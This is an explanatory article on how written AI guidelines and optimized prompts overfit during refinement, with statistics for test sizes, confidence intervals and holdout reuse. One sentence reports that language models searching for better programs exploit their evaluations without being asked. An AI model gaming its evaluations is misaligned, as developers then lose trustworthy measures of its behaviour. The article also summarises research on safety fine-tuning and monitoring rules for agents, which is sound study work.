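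Harm categories are harder to separate than professions because one request can belong to several. A request for help spreading lies about a colleague, for example, involves both harassment and misinformation. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, dealt with this overlap by filtering. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, and fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. Another model had revised the safety answers to fit one of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, or subordination to humans.

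The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" models. The researchers removed every harassment example that also involved weapons, and every example of an illegal act that also involved misinformation. They could then test the harassment models on weapons and the illegal-acts models on misinformation without any overlap with the safety examples.

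The narrow training carried over surprisingly well. Even the worst of the eight narrow models gave about 56 percentage points fewer harmful responses than the original model. This may be because the models simply learned to refuse anything suspicious. The helpful examples in training make this less likely, but ruling it out would require a test with harmless requests about weapons or misinformation. The models did learn more than refusals, though. When the researchers asked them whether they agreed with various ethical statements, the models trained on the consequentialist and deontological constitutions leaned towards the theory they were trained on, even after narrow training. The subordinate models showed the expected pattern only weakly.

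The change in ranking matters more to a developer who has to choose between guidelines. The virtue constitution produced the safest model overall after broad training, but the consequentialist constitution did so after training only on harassment. On misinformation, the consequentialist, deontological and virtue constitutions did equally well after broad training, but the consequentialist one fell behind the other two after narrow training. These results show that the constitution that does best on a test close to the training data may not do best on a more distant one. They do not establish which constitution transfers best in general, because Del Pinal and colleagues tried only one base model and two narrow categories.

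In all of these test prompts, the user openly asks for something harmful. Good results on them are weak evidence of how a model will do on honeypot evaluations, where nobody asks for harm but the model has an opportunity to cause it.

### Separating overfitting from distance

Guidelines can do badly on a distant test without having overfitted. They may simply not cover the new cases, or the new cases may be harder. To distinguish these explanations, a developer can keep a near test set, with unused cases from the refinement families, and a far test set, with cases from new families or domains. The total drop then has two parts:

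refinement score − far score = (refinement score − near score) + (near score − far score)

Suppose the guidelines score 95 per cent on the refinement cases, 90 per cent on the near test and 70 per cent on the far test. Fitting the guidelines to individual cases accounts for 5 of the 25 points lost, and the move to new families accounts for the other 20.

The judge model's score without any guidelines helps to explain those 20 points. If it is 65 per cent on the near test and 60 per cent on the far one, the far cases are only slightly harder for the judge, but the benefit of the guidelines has shrunk from 25 points to 10. The guidelines still help, though much of their content, like the exception about colleagues' work in the patched rule, applies only to the families they came from.

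A developer who ran only the far test would see the 70 per cent but not know whether to remove narrow exceptions or collect cases from more families. A developer who intends to use the guidelines in new settings should also put some separate families into the validation set. If it contains only familiar families, the developer may keep choosing guidelines with exceptions that suit those families, and will not discover until the far test that the guidelines do worse on others.

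## How do written guidelines overfit?

The patched rule about confidences grew from 13 words to 35, while the weights of the judge model that applied it stayed the same. The rule still came to fit eight dilemmas at the expense of others, because each exception gave the answer to one case and extended it to others that only looked similar.

Refinement encourages overfitting. The language model that corrects the guidelines is usually given a few errors at a time, and the easiest way to fix an error without disturbing the rules that work is to add an exception. If a later case shows that the exception was too broad, the model adds an exception to the exception. Narrow rules do no visible harm on the refinement cases, so little prompts the model to delete them. The guidelines grow longer, and a growing share of the text applies to only one or two cases.

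People also overfit when they write prompts by hand. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "manual overfitting" for the usual way of writing a prompt, which is to edit it until it works on the few inputs the writer is looking at.

An automatic method can add a lot of text. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, had an optimizer rewrite the two prompts of an AI agent that researches questions and cites its sources. The optimizer learned from 24 training tasks, with another 24 for validation. The prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of the final text was an answer key to training questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's score rose by 0.20 on the validation tasks but only by 0.08 on 500 test tasks about other topics.

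Lumer and colleagues found that the answer key did not increase reward even on the training questions it answered. They attribute the gap instead to picking the best of several candidates on a small validation set with a noisy judge. The rest of the new text did help on unfamiliar topics. Memorized cases in guidelines are therefore a warning sign, but they don't prove that memorization caused a gap.

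### TextReg: discouraging long and narrow text

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied what happens when optimized prompts meet harder or slightly different tasks. They compare the loss, which in their main experiments is essentially the error rate, on two collections of cases:

gap = loss on cases from a different distribution − loss on the training cases

They define "prompt distributional overfitting" as optimization that lowers the loss on the training cases while the gap between that loss and the loss on new cases grows. This can happen even when the guidelines improve on both. Suppose refinement cuts the error rate from 30 to 10 per cent on the training cases and from 40 to 30 per cent on new cases. The gap has grown from 10 to 20 points, so this counts as overfitting. A developer should also check whether performance on new cases got worse.

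Fu and colleagues blame length and narrowness, which tend to increase together, and combine them in one measure:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

A token is a word or part of a word. A rule's scope measures, from 0 to 1, how relevant the rule is across all the inputs the prompt should handle. In a task about counting objects, a rule to list every item before counting has a high scope, and a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a very low one. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.2 has an inefficiency of 240, while a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20.

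The researchers never calculate this number during optimization because they cannot measure scope directly. Their method, TextReg, approximates it in three steps:

1. A language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for a single case and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also sees a list of the rules it accepted earlier and how often each has come up, so a lesson that recurs is more likely to pass.
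2. After each rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20 per cent, and a language model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, a language model writes instructions to shorten or generalize the text.
3. The next rewrite follows both the corrections and these instructions. Where they conflict, the correction takes priority.

Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, an earlier method that rewrites prompts in response to written criticism and does not limit their growth. TextReg calls the language model that rewrites the prompts about twice as often as TextGrad does, so they also ran a version of TextGrad with a similar number of calls to TextReg's. The table gives average accuracy across four models.

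| Test puzzles | TextGrad | TextGrad with extra calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Putting seven objects in order | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking five swapped objects | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

TextReg led ordinary TextGrad by 5 to 9 points. That lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.4 points when TextGrad used the extra calls to draft eight rewrites at each step and keep the one that best addressed the criticism. Much of the original lead may therefore come from more careful rewriting rather than from controlling length and scope.

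The researchers also tracked the prompts step by step, using two of the models and the seven-object puzzles. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while accuracy fell from 42.0 to 39.8 per cent, slightly worse than with no optimization. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens, with 47.0 per cent accuracy. Brevity alone was not enough, because another method, REVOLVE, ended with shorter prompts of 131 tokens but only 43.9 per cent accuracy.

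On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored higher than the starting prompt and about two points higher than TextReg's. A developer without a far test set would therefore have chosen TextGrad. The comparison is imperfect because the three-object scores come from the model used during optimization, while the other scores come from different models.

Written guidelines can also overfit to the model that applies them. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of seven other models worse at chess puzzles. A prompt optimized for another model improved all seven. A developer who refines guidelines with one judge model should retest them before using them with another.

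### How much of the gain carries over

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of a prompt's improvement is lost on new cases, using five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. GPT-5 had up to three rounds to improve a prompt for a smaller model. Of 19 runs, 17 ended with an edited prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases, so about a third of the gain was lost.

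The validation cases helped shape the prompts, so they were partly refinement cases. From the second round, GPT-5 saw every validation case that its last edit had fixed or broken, and in most runs the validation score also determined which version to keep. The sets were also small, and each run happened only once, so the average is a rough indication of what to expect.

One of the legal runs is probably the closest to an ethical dilemma, because the model has to apply a principle with exceptions to a short description of events. It must decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, which roughly means a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The starting prompt described the task in one sentence. GPT-5 expanded it into a six-step procedure, with a list of uses that do not count as hearsay and a "guardrail" under which some of them count after all.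 Accuracy on the 25 validation cases rose from 76 to 96 per cent. On the 49 test cases, the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36, because the new prompt corrected seven answers but introduced six new errors.

GPT-5 had instructions not to reuse the scenarios it saw, and Mitra and Mahmud checked for copying. Of the 19 returned prompts, 16 shared no run of eight words with any benchmark item. The other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-and-false answers. This check cannot find paraphrases, but the hearsay procedure doesn't read like a disguised list of cases. Text can still overfit without storing any case, if its distinctions are fitted to the particular refinement cases.

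Another run shows how closely a prompt can fit cases the optimizer has seen. The researchers tested an earlier version of the method on 64 hearsay cases. Optimization raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 when the optimizer had no access to these cases, and to 61 when the researchers gave it the cases as feedback.

### Refined rules that do worse than the originals

Overfitting is easier to examine when the rules are logical formulas instead of prose. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) refines rules that decide whether an AI agent has done something dangerous. Each rule combines predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "deletes files" or "contacts an external host". People label records of the agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and the program edits the rules where they disagree with the labels. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on the records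 used for refinement, so the rules never get worse on those records but can still get worse on new ones.

For agents that run code, the original expert rules missed one of 38 dangerous test records and wrongly flagged 31 safe ones. A simplified version of the method, which ranked predicates by basic statistics, refined these rules on separate records. The refined rules flagged no safe test records but missed 26 dangerous ones, and the F1 score fell from 0.698 to 0.480. An assistant's guidelines could develop the same problem if a developer kept adding exceptions to stop the assistant from being overcautious.

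The full method chooses predicates with inductive logic programming, a technique for finding logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program lists which predicates are true of each record that the current rules got wrong. A solver then looks for the smallest combination of predicates that matches every dangerous record the rules missed and none of the safe records they flagged. Suppose the rules missed a script that stole a password and flagged two scripts that only fetched information about software packages. The solver might return "reads credentials and contacts an external host". The program turns this combination into several possible edits and tests them on all the refinement records.

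Ma and colleagues prefer repairs with the fewest predicates because a simple combination is less likely to fit a handful of mistakes by accident. In the case of the junior's report, two predicates would repair the short rule about confidences ("it concerns a colleague's work and not anyone's health"), but so would one ("she has wronged someone"). The solver could find the simpler repair only if somebody had put "has wronged someone" on the list of predicates. AUTOSPEC's lists have 16 to 24 entries for each domain, and drawing up such a list for ethical dilemmas could be harder than writing the rules.

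The full method's reported F1 score on new code records is 0.980, but this figure is doubtful. It is identical to the method's score on its refinement records, and the counts behind it imply 48 dangerous records, while the other methods' counts imply 38. A separate experiment, which used 70 per cent of the records for refinement and 30 per cent for testing, gives better evidence. The F1 score fell between refinement and testing, from 0.973 to 0.957 for code and from 0.889 to 0.842 for household robots. Both drops are small, but the experiment did not include the simplified method, so it doesn't show how much inductive logic programming contributed.

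Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, ran into overfitting despite several precautions. They evolved lists of rules for rewording programming problems so that a language model would solve more of them. One rule replaces mathematical symbols with plain English. Each rule stated a pattern, an edit and any exceptions in at most 45 words, and each list had at most ten rules. They accepted a revised list only if the model solved more problems in a fresh batch with it than with the previous list, and they used a separate set of problems to choose the final list.

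The evolved rules also helped on test problems when the search began with six hand-written rules. When it began with an empty list, the search rediscovered some of the same rules and improved training accuracy, but the improvement did not carry over to the test set. Akli and colleagues give no figures for this run, so the size of the failure is unclear. They suggest that the hand-written rules had steered the search towards patterns that generalize. A developer learning guidelines from dilemmas might also do better to start with a few sensible principles than with none.

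Their search could also delete a rule at random and keep the shorter list if it solved more problems. On one of the two benchmarks, a deletion produced the final list for both models they tried. Developers can do something similar with written guidelines by removing each exception in turn and checking whether the validation score falls.

### What may differ for dilemmas

Most of these experiments concern puzzles, programming, research and technical safety, so their gaps don't predict the gap for ethical guidelines. Some features of dilemmas would probably make overfitting worse. A dilemma often comes with a single recorded answer and no reason, so the language model has to guess why its rule was wrong. In the experiment on research agents, the optimizer normally received separate feedback on each aspect of a citation, such as whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.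 When Lumer and colleagues reduced this feedback to one number, the optimized prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompts. People also disagree about dilemmas more than about arithmetic, so some exceptions will only reflect who happened to judge the case.

However, a bad exception might have less effect when a judge model applies the guidelines. The model already encodes a good deal of moral knowledge and might not apply a rule where the result would be absurd, while a logical formula would apply it regardless.

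Narrowness is also a less reliable sign of overfitting in ethics. A doctor's duty of confidentiality is a legitimate exception to many ordinary rules about sharing information, but it may apply to only a few cases in a general collection. TextReg's measure would count it as inefficient, and Inverse Constitutional AI's relevance threshold might remove it. A developer can ask whether anyone can justify an exception without mentioning the case that prompted it, rather than count how many cases it covers.

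### How description length limits the gap

The length of a guideline can be used to bound how much it is likely to overfit. Suppose first that someone writes a guideline without seeing any of the cases, and a judge model then applies it to n independent cases. The guideline's true score is the score it would get over all cases from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its score on the n cases exceeds its true score by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

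Refinement breaks this guarantee, because the developer chooses the text after seeing the cases, and among enough possible texts some will fit by luck. The solution is to give every possible text a probability P in advance, so that the probabilities add up to no more than 1. This assignment is called a prior. If δ is the total risk of error the developer will accept, each text receives the share δP of it. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP and solving for ε gives:

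generalization gap ≤ √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The term ln(1/P) is the description length of the text in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Less probable texts have longer descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for all possible texts at once, so it applies regardless of how the developer found the final one.

If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every sequence is equally likely, each token adds ln(50,000) = 10.8 nats, so guidelines of 200 tokens come to about 2,164 nats. Setting δ at 0.05 adds ln(1/δ), which is about 3. With 1,000 refinement cases, the limit is √(2,167 / 2,000) = 1.04. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 rules nothing out.

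But most of those sequences are gibberish. A language model gives ordinary sentences a much higher probability. If it encodes them at about 2 nats per token, the description length falls to 400 nats.

| Guidelines | Prior | Refinement cases | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | All sequences equally likely | 1,000 | 1.04 |
| 200 tokens | Language model, 2 nats per token | 1,000 | 0.45 |
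| 200 tokens | Language model, 2 nats per token | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 20 tokens | Language model, 2 nats per token | 1,000 | 0.15 |

With a limit of 0.45, guidelines that score 90 per cent in refinement could still score 45 per cent on new cases, which is worse than guessing between two options. The limit is weak because a text of 400 nats could in principle hold the answers to more than 570 yes-or-no dilemmas, at no more than 0.69 nats of information per answer. Cutting the text to a tenth of its length lowers the limit about as much as collecting ten times as many cases.

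*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a prompt's performance on a dataset generalizes if the cases greatly outnumber the tokens in the prompt, but may not if the prompt is about as long as the dataset.

Actual gaps are often far smaller than these limits, which allow for the worst text anyone could have chosen. In *Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization* (2024), Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues observed that prompts for classifying images overfit surprisingly little, and used a language-model prior to explain why. In slides about the work, *Understanding prompt engineering does not require rethinking generalization* (2024), they state that a search for such prompts "will not overfit". That claim may be reasonable for short prompts and thousands of labelled images, but it is a poor guide to long lists of exceptions learned from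 a few dozen dilemmas.

### Tighter limits from a better prior

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, looked for useful limits on overfitting with only a few hundred cases. Their main idea is to give the language model the prompt's purpose before using it to compute the prompt's probability. This improves the prior, so the prompt has a shorter description. "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 39.6 nats to describe with no context, but 26.9 after a short introduction about detecting hate speech.

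The prior can also come from data. In their theorem, a developer uses m of the n cases to find an introduction that makes good prompts probable. For a single final prompt, the limit on the average gap is:

average gap ≤ √(2σ² × average description length / (n − m))

Here σ describes how widely the loss on individual cases can vary. If each answer is either right or wrong, σ is at most ½, and the formula becomes √(average description length / 2(n − m)). This is the earlier limit without the term for δ, because it concerns the average over many possible samples rather than one particular sample. The m cases used for the prior are subtracted from the total, so the method helps only if they shorten the description enough to make up for the smaller sample.

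Madras and colleagues tested the idea by optimizing questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash used to recognize hate speech. They used a related formula that gives an upper limit on the error rate itself, with 90 per cent confidence. Optimizing for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question that listed protected characteristics and harmful intentions. The question came to 83 nats, roughly 2 per token. Its error rate was 8.7 per cent in refinement and 14.1 per cent on the test, and the formula's upper limit was above 100 per cent.

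When they optimized for the limit instead, with the introduction about hate speech as the prior, they got "Is this hate speech?" This question came to 17.4 nats, and its error rate was 13.1 per cent in refinement and 11.2 per cent on the test. The guaranteed limit was 46.8 per cent, which is over four times the test error but no longer meaningless. A prior learned from earlier prompts lowered the test error to 10.4 per cent but weakened the guarantee to 69.5 per cent. The confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shorter questions are better.

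The theorem also depends on assumptions that collections of dilemmas can easily violate:

- The cases must be independent draws from the same source as the future ones. OffTheRails has 400 items but only 50 stories, so for this purpose it may be closer to 50 cases than 400. The theorem also offers no protection against distribution shift.
- The loss must not have extreme values too often. A right-or-wrong score always meets this condition.
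- The prior may depend only on the m cases, which the developer must choose at random. If the introduction reflects what went wrong on the other cases, the description length will be too low and the guarantee no longer holds.

The limit for held-out cases doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the developer finishes writing it before using those cases. Without the description length, the earlier formula gives a limit of 0.04 for 1,000 held-out cases, compared with 0.45 for 1,000 refinement cases.

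## How many test cases are needed, and how often can they be reused?

A limit of four percentage points for 1,000 held-out cases is comfortable, but tests of learned guidelines usually use far fewer cases. Findeis and colleagues used 65 test pairs in their first AlpacaEval runs, *Geometry of Values* used 20 human-written dilemmas for each pair of values, and Multi-Agent Constitution Learning used 16 test documents. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the statistics for judging how much chance affects such scores.

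### The uncertainty of one score

Miller treats the test cases as a random sample from a much larger population of possible cases. The developer wants to know the score on the whole population but sees only the score on the sample. If the cases are independent and each answer is either right or wrong, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of cases. A score of 66 per cent on 65 pairs has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the interval is 66 ± 11.5, or roughly 54 to 78 per cent. The six AlpacaEval runs with flipped labels averaged 66 per cent and ranged from 54 to 72, which is about as much as one would expect them to vary. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

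The simple formula fails for small tests with very high or very low scores. For 18 right answers out of 20 it gives 90 ± 13, which runs past 100 per cent. Wilson's interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a score of 18 out of 20, the interval is about 70 to 97 per cent. A model with that score on one set of human-written dilemmas might fail on between 3 and 30 per cent of new ones. For the short rule about confidences, which got four out of four, the interval is 51 to 100 per cent.

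A judge model may also answer the same case differently on different occasions. Miller separates this from the luck of which cases are in the test:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + average variance within a case) / n

Asking the judge several times about each case and averaging the answers reduces only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where all levels of difficulty are equally common, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If the judge answers in one word, such as "keep" or "tell", the developer can instead use the probability it assigns to the right word. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, because that can change the answers themselves. In one of his examples, it triples the part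 of the variance that repeats cannot remove.

### Comparing two sets of guidelines

Developers usually want to know which of two texts is better, and small differences take a surprising number of cases to detect. A common standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of cases is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / (difference to detect)²

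Suppose one set of guidelines has a true agreement rate of 65 per cent and the other 70 per cent. If each is tested on different cases, the variance is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.4375, and the formula gives about 1,370 cases for each set.

Far fewer cases are needed if both sets judge the same ones, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one set is right in a fifth of the cases, a five-point difference in accuracy means that the better set alone is right in 12.5 per cent of all cases and the other alone in 7.5 per cent. The variance of the difference per case falls to 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 shared cases are enough. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever possible, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

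Accounting for the use of the same test cases in a comparison can change whether a published gain is distinguishable from zero. Henneking and Beger's second revision raised agreement from 71.2 to 76.2 per cent on 500 pairs. If the two versions are treated as though they had judged different pairs, the confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.4 to 10.4 points. If they are compared pair by pair, and exactly one version was right on a fifth of the pairs, the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points, which excludes zero. Publishing the results for every case would let readers calculate the correct interval.

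*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives a clearer example, from a task in which language models decide whether evidence supports a claim. Two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but on 120 held-out cases one scored 8.3 points higher than the other, a difference of ten cases. The higher-scoring prompt solved every case that any of the alternative prompts solved, so all ten differences were in its favour. Two equally good prompts would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 500 comparisons.

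Developers can also read too much into a good score on a small test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises AI agents and checks them on held-out cases. On its largest collection, one round of revision raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper treats this close match as good evidence of generalization, but the held-out improvement is a net gain of only two cases. Even if no other results changed, and each of those two was equally likely to get better or worse, both would get better by chance one time in four. The other collections had only four to eight held-out cases each, and the paper concedes that those scores reveal little beyond gross failure.

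### Families of similar cases

All these figures assume independent cases. Dilemmas from one scenario family tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one adds less information. The intra-family correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. At 0, the result on one case says nothing about the rest of its family. At 1, the guidelines get whole families right or wrong. With m cases in every family:

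effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For each pair of values in *Geometry of Values*, a random split would produce roughly 400 test dilemmas, spread about evenly over 20 scenario types. If the correlation between results within a type (ρ) is 0.2, those dilemmas give as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83, independent cases. A score of 70 per cent then has a margin of error of ±9.8 points, instead of the ±4.5 it would have if all 400 were independent.

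Writing more dilemmas of the same types hardly helps. If ρ is 0.2, a test set with 20 families is equivalent to at most 100 independent cases, however many dilemmas each family contains. The same 400 dilemmas split into 100 families of four would be equivalent to 250 independent cases.

The developer doesn't have to guess ρ, because Miller's clustered standard error uses the results themselves:

clustered standard error = √(standard error² + S / n²)

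S is the sum of the products of the two cases' differences from the average score, taken over every pair of cases in the same family, with each pair counted twice. If family members tend to be right or wrong together, S is positive and the error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary error on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages. Counting the five translations of a dilemma as five cases would cause the same problem. With only a few families, even the clustered error tends to be too small.

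### The best of several candidates

The best validation score among several versions can overstate how well that version will do on new cases. Suppose 20 versions all have a true agreement of 65 per cent, and each judges its own 100 independent cases. Each score has a standard error of 4.8 points, and the highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score near 74 per cent by luck alone, and should fall back to 65 per cent on new cases.

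If all 20 versions judge the same 100 cases, chance affects their scores in partly the same way. If exactly one of any two versions is correct on a fifth of the cases, the expected best score is about 71 per cent.

The table shows how these problems shrink as the number of test cases grows. The second column is based on an assumed score of 65 per cent. The third is for two versions tested on the same cases, assuming that exactly one version is correct on a fifth of them. The last is for two versions tested on separate cases.

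| Independent cases | Margin of error | Smallest difference a test can reliably detect | Expected best score of 20 versions whose true agreement is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points | 16 points | 77% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 12 points | 74% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 6 points | 69% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4 points | 68% |

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse and proposes a way to report results that allows for it. The developer ends the search, freezes a shortlist of candidates, and takes a pool of cases that the search did not use. A program repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to weight the candidates, and scores the weighted mix on the other part, then averages the results. With the setting used in the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scores 74 per cent gets only about 9 per cent more weight than one that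 scores 65. The estimate is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, which is of limited use to someone who will deploy a single text. That person can simply test the chosen text on fresh cases.

### Selection in the deep-research study

Lumer and colleagues used an optimizer to improve the prompts of their research agent. It produced six rewrites and kept the one with the best score on 24 validation tasks, where the average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 test tasks, which covered 254 other topics, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with an interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The prompts had improved overall, although the agent did worse on 147 test tasks and better on 287.

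Chance may explain why the validation gain, 0.202, was so much larger than the test gain. Lumer and colleagues' figures imply that the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across test tasks. If the validation tasks varied as much, a gain measured on 24 of them has a standard error of about 0.065. The two gains then differ by just under two standard errors. A difference that large would be fairly unlikely by chance for a rewrite chosen in advance, but it is not surprising for the best of six.

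Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimization twice with different random seeds. Test scores again improved, by 0.130 and 0.112, but the validation gain exceeded the test gain by amounts ranging from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs. They count this variation as evidence that lucky selection, not the copied answer key, caused the excess. This is not conclusive, because each run produced different prompts, which may have contained different amounts of copied material.

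Their other evidence is that the first run's prompts gained only 0.090 on the 24 training questions. But the training set is no larger than the validation set, so this gain has a similar standard error and doesn't firmly rule out a true gain of 0.2. Lucky selection is still the more likely explanation, but the evidence against memorization is weaker than the evidence that the prompts improved.

The test tasks are also grouped by topic, with about two tasks per topic, but the interval for the test gain treats them as independent. A correlation of 0.2 between tasks on the same topic would widen the interval by only about a tenth. Spreading the tasks over 254 topics avoided the greater loss of information that 20 large topics would have caused.

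### What repeated scores give away

So far the developer has used each test once, but in practice people often reuse the same test after each revision. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* calculates the held-out pass rate after every iteration. This is harmless only if nobody uses that rate to decide when to stop.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how someone can raise a test score using only the scores of earlier submissions. The person submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote of the kept sheets. On average, the kept sheets are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 200 random sheets for 100 two-option dilemmas, the final sheet would match nearly 80 per cent of the recorded answers, even if the person had not read any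 of the dilemmas.

Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50 per cent accuracy. They used half the records for training and half as the holdout, or test set. A simulated analyst discarded attributes whose correlation with the label was weak or differed in direction between the two halves, then built a classifier from the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63 per cent on both halves but about 50 per cent on fresh data. A developer who keeps an exception only if it helps on both the refinement and the test cases is making the same mistake. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language models searching for better programs also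 exploit their evaluations, even when nobody asks them to.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the developer and the holdout. Applied to guidelines, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a version of the guidelines, and the program scores it on both the refinement cases and the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the refinement score. The developer learns only that the scores are close.
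3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer cannot work out the exact holdout score by submitting slightly different versions. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy and prevented the false discovery.

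The holdout in that experiment had 10,000 records. Read literally, the theorem requires over a million holdout cases to guarantee that 20 answers stay within ten points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in their proof for practical use. About 330 cases would give the same assurance for 20 versions if the developer had written them all before seeing any results. A team with 100 dilemmas can still use the idea of hiding small differences, but the formal guarantee would not apply.

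### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It reveals a score only when there is a clear improvement:

1. The program stores the best score so far and a step size, such as five points.
2. When a new version arrives, the program scores it on the hidden cases.
3. If the score beats the stored one by more than the step, the program rounds it to the nearest step, stores it and announces it.
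4. Otherwise, the program repeats the old score.

Suppose the best score so far is 70 per cent. Versions that score 73 or 40 per cent both get the reply "70", while one that scores 76 per cent gets "75". The developer therefore learns very little about the hidden cases from most edits.

A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step. It requires a new submission to improve on the best one by at least one standard error, calculated from the paired differences between the two. If exactly one of the two is correct on 20 of 100 dilemmas, the required improvement is about 4.5 percentage points.

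Blum and Hardt tried the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest about photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. If one person uses several accounts, the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A developer who gives ten AI agents a Ladder each and pools their findings should count them as ten accounts.

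Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further and gave an AI agent a single bit instead of a score, indicating only whether its latest model was the best so far. On eight machine-learning tasks, the agents did at least as well with this bit as with full scores. This suggests that developers of guidelines may lose little by searching with such sparse feedback. The main drawback may be that one bit doesn't show which dilemmas went wrong, so the developer still needs refinement cases for diagnosis.

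### Does the reassuring evidence apply to small collections?

Reusing test sets has often done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for the first collection and 1.1 for the second. If later models had improved mainly by fitting quirks of the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

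Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they changed only how they selected images from the same pool, average accuracy moved by about 14 points. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated all the models' scores by a similar amount. Their result therefore supports using an old test to rank models more than trusting the scores themselves.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison using 120 competitions. The organizers had usually divided the test cases at random into a public part, which teams could query repeatedly, and a private part for the final ranking. Most competitions showed little or no overfitting, and even among the top entries the effect was typically below one percentage point.

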